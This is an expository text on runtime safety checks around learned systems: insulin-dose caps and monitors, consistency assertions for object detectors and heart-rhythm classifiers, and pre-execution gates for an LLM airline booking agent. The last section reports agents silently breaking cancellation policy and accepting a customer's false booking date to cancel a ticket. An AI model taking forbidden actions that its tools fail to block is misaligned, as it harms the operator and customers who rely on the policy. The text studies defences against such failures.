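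Simple sensors could also supply some of the facts that these rules need. A current meter can show whether a stove is on, and a force sensor in the robot's wrist can show whether a jug is full. No simple sensor can identify a flat grey object as a laptop, so the designer can only choose what the rule should assume when the model is unsure. Treating every unidentified object as electronic would protect more laptops, but the robot would then refuse to pour water into an unfamiliar vase.

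## Dose limits around neural networks that deliver insulin

Insulin keeps working in the body for hours after a pump stops, whereas a robot arm usually does no further harm once it stops. A check on insulin doses therefore has to act long before the danger appears.

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. People with the condition need a small background supply of insulin all day and larger doses for meals. An automated insulin delivery system manages part of this dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin.

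Glucose sensors measure the fluid between cells, where glucose levels lag behind those in the blood (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). Fast-acting insulin also takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and peaks after one to two hours. A system that waits for glucose to rise after a meal is therefore always late, and most current systems still need the user to announce meals. Neural networks are attractive because they might learn to anticipate the rise.

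The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Long periods above it damage blood vessels, while levels below 70 can cause confusion, seizures and death. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in *GlucOS*, note that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Pumps can't remove insulin they have delivered, so the remedy for an overdose is to eat sugar, which a person can't do while asleep or unconscious.

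### What the rules limit

The simplest rule is a maximum dose. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) recommends stopping the pump once it has delivered a maximum amount, set for the individual patient, in a given period. A limit on single doses is not enough, because faulty software can repeat a permitted dose. Pumps limit the size of a bolus, a dose delivered all at once, but generally not how often one can be given. For this reason, OpenAPS, an open-source project for people who build their own systems, does not let its basic dosing software give boluses. The software can still adjust the background rate, which many systems cap at a multiple of the patient's normal rate, according to DiabetesNet's *Comparison of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*.

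Doses also add up because each one works for hours. A second rule therefore caps the *active insulin*, the amount delivered but not yet used up. No sensor measures this amount, so software estimates it from the pump's records. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, model the insulin as passing through two compartments under the skin, each of which empties at a rate proportional to its contents. Between meals, they set the cap at

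$$I_{\max} = K \cdot \frac{2b}{60k},$$

where $b$ is the patient's background rate in units per hour and $k$ is the emptying rate per minute. The fraction is the amount that stays active when the pump delivers only background insulin. With illustrative values of $b = 1$ and $k = 0.016$, it is 2.1 units. Bertachi and colleagues use $K = 1.3$ by day and 1.1 at night, which gives caps of 2.7 and 2.3 units.

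Choosing the cap is difficult because meals need much more insulin than this. In an earlier trial, the same research group used a single higher cap designed for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. Bertachi and colleagues found that such a cap rarely takes effect at other times, so it allows too much insulin once the meal has been digested. Their newer rule starts from the lower cap and raises it after a meal only if glucose stays high.

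The third rule reduces or suspends delivery when the software predicts low glucose. A simple way to predict it is to fit a straight line to recent readings. GlucOS, which Venugopalan and colleagues built, does this for its alerts, using the last 20 minutes of readings to predict the next 15. If the readings are 105, 99, 93, 87 and 81, glucose is falling by 1.2 mg/dL a minute and at that rate will reach 63 in 15 minutes, so the phone alerts the user. Suspending delivery at that point helps only a little because the insulin already under the skin keeps working. The alert helps more because it gives the user time to eat something.

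If readings stop arriving, the system can't calculate a dose. Blauw and colleagues recommend that after 10 to 20 minutes without readings, the system should return to the patient's preset background rate and raise an alarm. This is a better fallback than stopping the pump for long, because the body needs some insulin even without food. But the preset rate is safe only if the patient's needs are close to normal, and someone who has just exercised hard may need less.

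### The same cap with a correct and a false reading

Suppose a patient has 3.0 units of active insulin, and each unit will eventually lower glucose by 40 mg/dL. The sensor reads 278 mg/dL and the algorithm aims for 110. It calculates a total need of $(278 - 110)/40 = 4.2$ units, subtracts the 3.0 already active and proposes 1.2. With a cap of 3.5 units, the check permits

$$\min(1.2,\; 3.5 - 3.0) = 0.5 \text{ units}.$$

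If the reading is right, this does the patient little harm. Ignoring food and the body's own glucose production, 3.5 units will bring the level down to 138, still well within the target range. The algorithm can give more insulin later, as the amount of active insulin falls.

Now suppose the sensor still reads 278, but the true level is 200. The patient needs no more insulin, because the 3.0 active units are enough to bring glucose down to 80. The algorithm proposes the same dose as before, and the check again cuts it to 0.5 units.

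| Dose given | Total active insulin | True glucose falls to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 units | 80 mg/dL |
| 0.5 units, with the cap | 3.5 units | 60 mg/dL |
| 1.2 units, without the cap | 4.2 units | 32 mg/dL |

The cap turns a life-threatening overdose into a milder one because it relies on the pump's records, which the sensor error doesn't affect. Predictive suspension doesn't help in this shared-input failure because it uses the same false reading, predicts a fall from 278 to 138 and lets the dose through.

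The cap also gives less protection if the error lasts. As the body uses up the insulin, the active amount falls below 3.5 and the check allows another dose. A sensor that keeps reading too high can therefore hold the active insulin near the cap while the true glucose keeps falling. Blauw and colleagues warn that an inaccurate sensor can go unnoticed for 12 or even 48 hours, until the patient's next fingerprick test. A false high reading can also raise the cap under the rule that raises it after meals.

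The error in the example is 39%, far above the average of about 12% that Blauw and colleagues cite for the better sensors of 2016. With a 12% error, the reading would be 224 and the algorithm would propose nothing. Rare large errors therefore matter more than the average. A second sensor could reveal many of these large errors, but developers disagreed about whether the added safety justified wearing two.

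### The University of Virginia trials

Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested neural networks that deliver insulin to people. To save computation, they trained a network to imitate an established algorithm that uses a mathematical model of the patient to predict glucose and choose a dose. According to the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), the network needed a sixth as much computation as the original algorithm, which would make it easier to run on the pump itself.

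Fifteen adults used both the network and the original algorithm in a hotel, for 20 hours each. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original algorithm, a difference of 17 minutes over 20 hours. Time below 70 mg/dL was also nearly the same, at 1.9% and 1.8%.

In 2025 the researchers tested a much smaller network in six adults, who used it for a week in their normal lives and their usual treatment for another week. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that the network takes up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500 in the previous version. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its commands were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose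 was below 70 mg/dL.

At the sensitivity in the example above, an error of 31.7 thousandths of a unit would change glucose by only about 1.3 mg/dL. But if the network gave a command every five minutes and each was too high by that amount, the extra insulin would come to 0.38 units an hour. The 99% figure also leaves out the largest errors, which matter most for safety. At the same rate, the remaining 1% would be about three commands a day, and the figure does not show how large their errors were.

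In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), patients spent 66.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the network and 63.3% with their usual treatment. Time below 70 mg/dL was higher with the network, at 1.6% compared with 0.9%, and nobody had a serious adverse event.

The university's announcement doesn't describe any hand-written limits around the network in the 2024 trial, and neither the abstract of the 2025 trial nor the account by Rodrigues and colleagues describes any around the smaller network. But such limits may well have been in place, because artificial pancreas researchers have long used layered designs in which a separate safety module can reduce a dose. The perfect agreement below 70 mg/dL may therefore have arisen because the network learned to give no insulin at low glucose, or because a rule set both versions'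 doses to zero.

The trials show that a network can deliver insulin to a few people for a short time without obvious harm. They do not measure the limits' coverage, which is the share of dangerous doses that the limits would catch. To calculate it, the researchers would need a set of dangerous proposed doses and a count of how many the limits blocked. The lack of obvious harm does not show that the limits work, because the network may never have proposed a dangerous dose.

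The trials were also too small to rule out serious failures. Six people using the network for a week gives 42 days of use. Even if nothing serious happens in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one event every 14 days, at 95% confidence. The university has since planned a trial with 50 participants, including four weeks on an AI version of the system. That would give a much better estimate of how often something goes wrong, but it still wouldn't show what the limits would do with a badly wrong dose.

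### Testing a limit with a deliberate overdose

Venugopalan and colleagues tested this in simulation with GlucOS. They wanted patients to be able to use any dosing network, even a malicious one, so their limit doesn't depend on how the network works. A simple, conventional controller runs beside the network and calculates its own dose from the current glucose level and the active insulin. The check adds up the difference between the two doses over the past three hours. The network's total may exceed the simple controller's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, and beyond that the check cuts the network's doses.

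This rule is based on the idea that all correct algorithms deliver about the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, because food and the body's glucose production determine how much the patient needs. A good network can deliver insulin earlier, but shouldn't deliver much more in total. If it delivers insulin for a predicted meal that the patient doesn't eat, the body's glucose production should gradually use up the extra insulin.

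Venugopalan and colleagues ran tests on 21 virtual patients, whose glucose was in the target range 88.44% of the time with a well-trained network and no dose limit. They then multiplied every dose by ten. Glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL the whole time without the limit, which would have been fatal. When the limit was applied, the patients spent 78.22% of the time in range, more than the 70% that doctors recommend.

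This is strong evidence that the limit stops gross overdoses. But the simple controller alone achieved 82.48% time in range, so a malicious network still did some harm within the limit. Time in range also doesn't separate low glucose from high, so it isn't the best measure of safety here. The designers aimed to keep time below 70 mg/dL under 4%, and the 78.22% doesn't show whether they did.

The test also covered only extreme attacks. A network that stays just inside the limit could be harder to stop. For a patient who needs one unit of background insulin an hour, the network can deliver three units more than the patient needs. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, those three extra units could lower it by up to 120 mg/dL, minus whatever glucose the body produces in the meantime.

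When the network worked well, the limit slightly reduced average time in range, from 88.44% to 86.84%. The reduction was larger for some groups. In virtual adolescents, the network alone improved on the simple controller by 3.3 percentage points, but with the limit it improved by only 0.4. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) also used a separate safety module in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*. The module uses the glucose level and trend to adjust doses from a network that learned by trial and error. Their virtual patients spent a median of 87.45% of the time in range and had no severe lows.

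One person has used the full GlucOS system in real life. During a week with the network, the system used the simple controller's command 27.1% of the time, and the two controllers agreed 33.0% of the time. The patient's glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never below 70 mg/dL. The limit intervened often, but nobody knows how many of the rejected doses would have caused harm. Some were probably safe doses whose rejection did little harm because the simple controller's dose was nearly as good.

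GlucOS also checks whether insulin is having the expected effect. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than the software predicts, GlucOS stops delivery, and if this lasts more than two hours, the user has to take over. This check can detect when a normal dose has become too large for the patient's current state, which a dose limit can't. Over 90 days, the check was triggered 9.0% of the time, but never long enough for the user to have to take over. In the one week that the researchers reviewed with the patient, exercise caused every episode of 30 minutes or longer.

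Venugopalan and colleagues also used formal proofs to check the code that delivers insulin, and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were correct, but less prominent parts, such as user settings, had bugs that affected the algorithms in subtle ways. A dose limit that works correctly can still permit too much insulin if it gets the wrong background rate from the settings.

### Injecting faults into simulated insulin systems

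In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, part of a project led by Homa Alemzadeh, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) tested many kinds of dosing failure besides a tenfold overdose. They injected faults into OpenAPS and a second controller, each connected to a simulator with ten virtual patients. Neither controller was a neural network, but a monitor can check doses from any source.

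The faults changed values inside the controller by setting them to zero or to their permitted maximum, freezing them, or adding an error. Each simulation covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, like a night after dinner. Each controller went through 8,820 simulations, with different patients, starting glucose levels, and fault times and durations.

OpenAPS already had a maximum dose and an algorithm that adjusts itself, but 33.9% of the simulations still led to a hazard, defined as a high and rising risk of low or high glucose. The false values stayed within the range that the software accepts, and a maximum doesn't block a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the moment. The share of simulations that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% between patients, so the same limit can protect some people much better than others.

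Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a monitor whose rules depend on the situation. One of them is

$$G < G_{\text{target}} \;\land\; G' < 0 \;\land\; I' = 0 \;\land\; I > \beta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not increase insulin},$$

where $G$ is glucose, $I$ is active insulin and a prime means the rate of change. In words, the pump must not deliver more when glucose is below target and falling, and the active insulin is steady and above a threshold $\beta$. People wrote the form of the rules, but software set thresholds such as $\beta$ for each patient, using simulated faults. The monitor is therefore partly learned, although an engineer can still read every rule.

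The next table compares it with other monitors. A miss is a hazard without a timely warning, and a false alarm is a warning not followed by a hazard.

| Monitor | OpenAPS: misses | OpenAPS: false alarms | Second controller: misses | Second controller: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medical guidelines | 32% | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Model that predicts the next glucose level | 33% | 2% | under 1% | 1% |
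| Situation rules, thresholds not fitted | 21% | 1% | under 1% | 5% |
| Situation rules, thresholds fitted to the patient | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| Neural network | 1% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Rules based on general guidelines did badly. They require glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL and not to change too fast, so they often fire only after the problem has started. With the second controller they fired almost constantly. The fitted rules did slightly better overall than the neural network and were much easier to inspect.

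The false alarm rate is higher when counted over a whole night, with a decision every five minutes. The fitted rules raised a false alarm in 10% to 12% of the simulations without a hazard, and the neural network did so in 17% to 24%. Some of these alarms may have been responses to a real fault that did no harm, but they would probably still annoy a user they woke.

Fitting the thresholds also makes the results look better than they might be in practice, because the training and test faults were of the same kinds. When Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds from fault-free data instead, the monitor gave no alert in 9% of the hazardous simulations. In tests on three patients, the monitor missed 21% to 28% of hazards with thresholds learned from other people's data, compared with 2% or less with thresholds learned from the patient's own. A new user would therefore need several days of personal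 data before the monitor worked well.

The fitted rules gave about two hours' warning on average, but this was often too late to prevent the hazard. When the monitor could also change the dose, it detected nearly all the hazards but prevented only 54.0% of them, and its unnecessary corrections caused eight new ones. Stopping the pump can't remove insulin already delivered, and Zhou and colleagues note that having only an insulin pump limited what any monitor could achieve. Some experimental systems could make a stronger correction because they have a second pump for glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

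Better planning can also help. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) uses neural networks to predict glucose further ahead and choose a series of corrective doses within constraints that experts wrote. In simulation, this prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a method using only rules and 52.7% for one using only data. However, it puts a learned component back into the safeguard. The paper also counts 92 US recalls of artificial pancreas systems over about a decade, including some related to stopped delivery and wrong doses, but the total doesn't show how many of them a dose limit could have prevented.

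The detection rates in the table depend on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that the glucose sensor is accurate or that separate software catches its errors, which does not hold in the worked example. Some of the injected faults gave the controller a false glucose value while the monitor still received the true one, much as the best emergency braking in the openpilot experiments had its own distance reading. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong sensor reading could mislead both the controller and the monitor.

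## Consistency checks on object detectors and heart-rhythm classifiers

Limits on insulin doses work because doctors know roughly how much is too much. An object detector's output has no comparable limit, since "a car 30 metres ahead" is an ordinary output whether or not there is a car. But a detector's outputs can contradict one another. If it reports a car in one video frame, nothing in the next and the car again in the third, at least one output is probably wrong, and code can detect this without separate information about what was on the road.

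Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general tool in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A *model assertion* is a short function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is zero if it finds nothing wrong. Engineers can use the score to log a problem for later or to trigger a response, such as switching off an autopilot.

### Three contradictions in code

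The flicker rule looks for objects that vanish and come back:

```
for each object:
    if it is present, then absent, then present again within T seconds:
        raise an alarm
```

To match boxes that belong to the same car in successive frames, the code relies on other software that gives each new box a number and keeps that number while the box persists. A single appearance or disappearance raises no alarm because cars often drive into and out of view. With the time window T set to one second, a cyclist whose box disappears for half a second and then returns triggers the rule, but one whose box disappears for two seconds does not.

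The alarm also comes late, because until the object returns, the gap looks the same as a departure. This doesn't matter for sorting recorded video, but a car may need to brake during the gap. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video on small devices, has a rule that acts sooner. When the detector loses a confirmed object, the software keeps the object for up to two consecutive missed detections, provided that the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. Allowing more misses would bridge longer gaps but also keep more objects that had really gone.

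Another rule compares a camera with a lidar:

```
for each object in the lidar's list:
    if no object in the camera's list overlaps it:
        raise an alarm
```

This check follows an example from Kang and colleagues. It loops over only the lidar's list, so it doesn't flag objects that only the camera detects. A second loop that checks the camera's list against the lidar's would catch them.

The same approach works for medical signals. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that a neural network can recognise in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis, so a network that switches to "fibrillation" for ten seconds and then back to "normal" contradicts the definition:

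```
for each 30-second stretch of the recording:
    if the class changes from A to B and back to A:
        raise an alarm
```

The rule doesn't identify which of the two classes is wrong. It also misses the error if the network classifies the whole recording as normal when the patient has atrial fibrillation.

### How often the alarms were right

Kang and colleagues tested six rules on four tasks. For each rule they drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong.

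| What raises an alarm | Task | Alarms with a wrong model output |
|---|---|---|
| A face changes name, gender or hair colour within a scene | TV news | 100% |
| The heart rhythm changes and changes back within 30 seconds | ECG classification | 100% |
| A vehicle vanishes and returns | Street video | 96% |
| A vehicle appears only briefly | Street video | 88% |
| Three vehicles overlap heavily | Street video and self-driving data | 100% |
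| Camera and lidar disagree | Self-driving data | 98% |

These are good results for rules that each took at most 60 lines of code. The other 4% of alarms about vanishing vehicles and 12% of alarms about briefly appearing ones came from mistakes in the software that matched boxes between frames. The figures are approximate because they rest on only 50 alarms per rule, and the true value for the 88% figure could be from about 76% to 95%. The 100% for heart rhythms is less impressive than it looks, because the guideline behind the rule largely determines what counts as an error.

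The more important finding concerns confidence. Detectors attach a confidence score to each box, and a common way to look for errors is to examine the boxes with low scores. Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors that each rule had found in the street video. Some had higher scores than about 94% of all the boxes, so a search among uncertain outputs would have missed them. (A vanished vehicle has no score of its own, so for flicker they averaged the scores of the boxes around the gap.)

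The alarms also helped train the detector. When a rule finds that a box is missing, software can fill it in from the neighbouring frames and use the result as a training example. Retraining on these corrections raised the street detector's accuracy score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without new human labels. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested the rules in systems that must react in real time, so the evidence better supports using them to improve a detector than to stop a car.

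### Right alarms and missed errors

The percentages in the table measure *precision*, the share of alarms that are right. They don't measure coverage, which here means the share of the model's errors that raise an alarm:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right alarms}}{\text{all alarms}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors that raise an alarm}}{\text{all errors}}.$$

Suppose a detector makes 200 errors in an hour of video, and the rules raise 50 alarms. If 48 of the alarms each flag a different error and the other two are false, precision is 96% but coverage is only 24%, because 152 errors raise no alarm. If the detector had made 2,000 errors, precision would still be 96% but coverage would be 2.4%. Nobody can tell these cases apart by examining the alarms, so someone has to search for errors in the data that raised none.

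Kang and colleagues measured coverage once, for labels made by people. They bought labels for 1,000 random frames of the street video from the company Scale AI, checked all 469 boxes by hand, and found the wrong class in 32. A rule that an object must keep the same class from frame to frame caught four of these errors, a coverage of 12.5%. The rule may do better on continuous video, since random frames give it fewer neighbouring frames to compare. Still, the result shows that coverage can be far below the precision of similar rules.

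In a follow-up study, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) removed every error that the rules about vanishing, briefly appearing and overlapping vehicles had flagged, then searched the remaining detections with software that had learned which sizes and speeds are normal for each kind of object. In five recorded scenes, 82% of the ten detections the software ranked as most suspicious were real errors, some with a confidence as high as 95%. Many of these false objects lasted for more than two frames without a gap, so they neither vanished nor appeared only briefly. The study doesn't report the total number of remaining errors, so it doesn't show what share of errors the original rules caught.

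A monitor can also have high coverage and low precision. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a small network to recognise from a lidar detector's internal activity when the detector had missed an object. The test set had 6,019 frames, and in 918 of them the detector missed at least one object in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead of the car. To catch 95% of those 918 frames, the monitor also raised false alarms on 75.9% of the others. That is about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, a precision of 18%. Catching only half of the 918 frames would raise precision to only about 27%, so a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable at either setting.

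The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing in the same test. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and that a crowded frame usually contains at least one object the detector detects with high confidence.

### Errors that look consistent

A consistency check can't detect an error that stays the same over time and affects every source it compares. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes one such check, which compares the class, distance, width and height of the objects in a camera's list and a lidar's list, within a zone around the car that depends on its speed and steering. If both lists are empty, the check returns "consistent", whether the road is empty or both detectors have missed a pedestrian. Aslam and colleagues tested the check with a model car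 in three laboratory scenes. It worked as intended each time, but none of the scenes included an object inside the zone that both detectors missed.

Recent data show how common such double misses are. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same recorded drives and noted which detector had found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the next table, calculated from their results, gives the share of objects missed by at least one detector that would cause a disagreement.

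| Distance | Both find it | Only one finds it | Neither finds it | Misses that cause a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 82% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 63% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 50% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 28% |
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 50% |

Even a perfect comparison in both directions would therefore flag only half of these objects. A loop over the lidar's list alone would flag 36% and do especially badly with small objects, because the camera was the only detector to find 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

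The two detectors also tend to miss the same objects. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same object 2.9% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about Mobileye's method of multiplying the failure rates of two perception systems, although Mobileye uses different detectors and counts only critical objects.

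These figures overstate the danger because Cao and colleagues count a badly misplaced box as a miss and include objects far from the car's path. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies missed objects in the same collection of drives by the effort needed to avoid them. On one of its measures, 70% to 84% of the missed objects posed no danger. Each system tested still missed several hundred objects in the most urgent category, though this count is an upper limit based on cautious assumptions.

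A gate that corrects distances has the same blind spot. *RACF* (2026) compares a depth camera's distance reading with a lidar's and calculates a weight from the difference $r$ between them:

$$w = \left[\text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \tau_{\text{low}}}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)\right]^{\gamma}.$$

"Clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. At $w = 0$ the system uses the camera's reading unchanged, and as $w$ rises it relies more on a repaired value. With illustrative thresholds of 1 and 3 metres and $\gamma = 1$, a difference of 2 metres gives a weight of 0.5. If the true distance is 20 metres and only the camera reads 58, the weight is 1 and the repaired value replaces the camera's reading. If both sensors read 58, the weight is 0 and the system accepts the false distance, as in the shared-input failure that defeated emergency braking.

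Consistency checks can miss errors when the outputs agree, so another approach is to monitor the driving conditions instead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from data how weather, time of day, type of road and image contrast relate to the detector's past mistakes. It can raise an alarm in conditions where the detector has often failed, even if the current outputs agree perfectly. People can read the learned rules, and one might be that the detector is reliable on a city street on a clear day. On recorded drives, the monitor improved safety more than the other monitors tested while keeping the system available. However, it can't recognise a single unusual error in conditions that are normally easy.

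### Faulty sensors beside the road

More sensors with overlapping views give a check more chances to find a contradiction. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) studied fixed roadside sensors that send object lists to automated vehicles. The two simulated sites, based on German test areas, were a 600-metre stretch of motorway with 12 radars and a city intersection with two lidars.

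Their software merges the lists and estimates the probability that each object exists. The estimate falls if an object breaks a physical limit, such as a speed of 80 m/s or a length of 25 metres, or if a second sensor with a clear view doesn't detect it. It also falls for anything less than 2 metres long and wide that moves faster than 20 m/s, since pedestrians and cyclists don't travel at 45 mph. Most of these rules reduce the estimate gradually. For an object $D$ metres from the nearest road surface, the software multiplies its belief in the object by

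$$e^{-D/3.5},$$

where 3.5 metres is a typical lane width. An object one lane width off the road keeps 37% of the original value, and one that is two lane widths away keeps 14%. A small error in the map therefore doesn't delete a real car.

Geissler and colleagues injected one fault at a time. In separate tests, they turned one radar by a few degrees and made the same radar's tracking software too quick to accept new objects. At the intersection, they blocked part of a lidar's view, as a splash of mud would. They compared averages over five-second intervals with averages from fault-free runs. Each fault produced a recognisable pattern, but the lidar blockage did so only when it covered enough of the view.

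The patterns can be misleading when read one sensor at a time. The oversensitive radar reported vehicles that weren't there, so its neighbours appeared to be missing objects even though they were working properly. On the motorway, engineers can identify the faulty radar because the sensors on both sides of it look worse. This is harder at the intersection, because if one lidar seems to miss more objects than before, either it is dirty or the other lidar is producing false detections.

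The method is designed to find a faulty sensor over many seconds, so it doesn't decide whether a particular object is real in time for a car to react. Geissler and colleagues report the patterns for three faults but no detection rate, so their results give little evidence of the method's coverage. They also assume that only one sensor is faulty at a time, which would be false if a software update degraded every sensor at once.

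### What FAME counted as a violation

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework that converts a written safety requirement into a small program that monitors a detector. Yang and Wang report that, in a driving simulator, FAME caught 93.5% of critical safety violations by YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. This detection rate is much higher than the 12.5% for human labels.

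The test's only requirement was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult scenes, and FAME raised an alarm in 29 of them.

The 93.5% therefore measures only how often the monitor caught violations of the one rule it was built to check. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. A violation was not necessarily dangerous. In one scene, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but the detector never lost the pedestrian. Other errors, such as a wrong distance, a missed cyclist or the detection of a pedestrian who doesn't exist, didn't count as violations.

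In both missed cases, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor again could not catch a steady, confident mistake. In a different scene, FAME raised an alarm when a pedestrian vanished from the detector's output for 12 frames in the glare of a low sun, but only because the detector had found that person earlier. It would have raised no alarm for someone who first stepped into the road during the glare.

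Yang and Wang propose closing the gap with a new rule that a true pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. This works in a simulator, which records what every object is. On the road, a monitor would need another source to identify true pedestrians, and if that source were reliable, the car could use it directly.

FAME raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenes, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scene. If each scene lasted a minute, that rate would mean about two false alarms an hour. Yang and Wang don't give a false-alarm rate for the 69 difficult scenes in which the detector met the requirement, though false alarms seem more likely there.

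### Comparing a driving model's reasons with its path

Some newer driving models produce a written explanation along with a planned path, and the two can contradict each other. For example, a model might write that it will stay in its lane and then plan a path that leaves it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests several ways to detect such mismatches. One monitor uses hand-written rules. Others use a language model to judge whether the explanation matches the path, which is given in coordinates relative to either the car or the lane.

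The judges with lane information did better than both the hand-written rules and the judges without lane information. The best combination, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, reached an F1 score of 0.82, a measure that is high only when precision and coverage are both high. With raw coordinates, the same model scored 0.61, less than the 0.71 of a far smaller model that had lane information. A car that stays in its lane through a bend moves sideways relative to its initial heading, so a judge without lane information can wrongly flag good driving as a contradiction.

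The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe paths that people had labelled as inconsistent with the explanation, whichever judge it used. But if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, it can write "the road is clear, continue" and plan a path straight ahead, and the explanation will match the path.

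## Pre-execution checks on an airline booking agent

Code that checks an airline booking agent can look up many of the facts it needs, because the airline has a record of who booked which ticket, when and at what fare, whereas a car has no independent record of what is on the road.

The agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up or cancelling a reservation. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, such as `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then makes another call or replies to the customer.

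### How a forbidden cancellation succeeds

The model receives the airline's rules on cancellations, baggage and refunds in a policy document, but the tools may not enforce them. One example is the airline in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) point out in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that its policy document contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. If the agent tries to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the tool cancels it and returns no error.

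In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) call this a *silent policy violation*. When they tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool returning an error. Some of these failures probably weren't policy violations, since booking the wrong flight doesn't produce an error either. Repeating failed conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the airline doesn't know which ones failed.

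### The four gates

A *gate* is a check on an agent's proposed tool call that runs before the tool does. Reddy and colleagues tested four.

| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | cancelling a reservation against the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown |
| Baggage allowance | charging the wrong price for bags, or removing bags against policy |
| Passenger count | changing the number of passengers |
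| Read before write | changing a record that the agent hasn't looked up |

Each gate is a small piece of Python code that reads the proposed call and the current database, then returns "allow" or "reject". It changes no data and calls no model. If the gate rejects the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result.

The core of the cancellation policy, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is that at least one of four conditions must hold:

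$$\text{booked} \le 24\text{ h ago} \;\lor\; \text{airline cancelled a flight} \;\lor\; \text{business class} \;\lor\; \text{insurance applies}.$$

Task 48 of the benchmark tests this with a customer who lies. According to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for a policy-enforcement tool, the customer claims to have booked that morning, but the record shows a booking 13 days old. With the gate in place, a forbidden cancellation goes like this:

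1. The customer asks to cancel, and the agent accepts the false date and calls `cancel_reservation`.
2. The gate reads the booking date from the database, so the 24-hour condition fails.
3. The other three conditions fail too, and the gate rejects the call.
4. The reservation stays as it was, and the agent can explain to the customer why it doesn't qualify.

Agents solved this task in 16 of 16 attempts with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The lie misled the model, but the gate's check didn't depend on it, just as a cap based on the pump's own records doesn't depend on the glucose reading.

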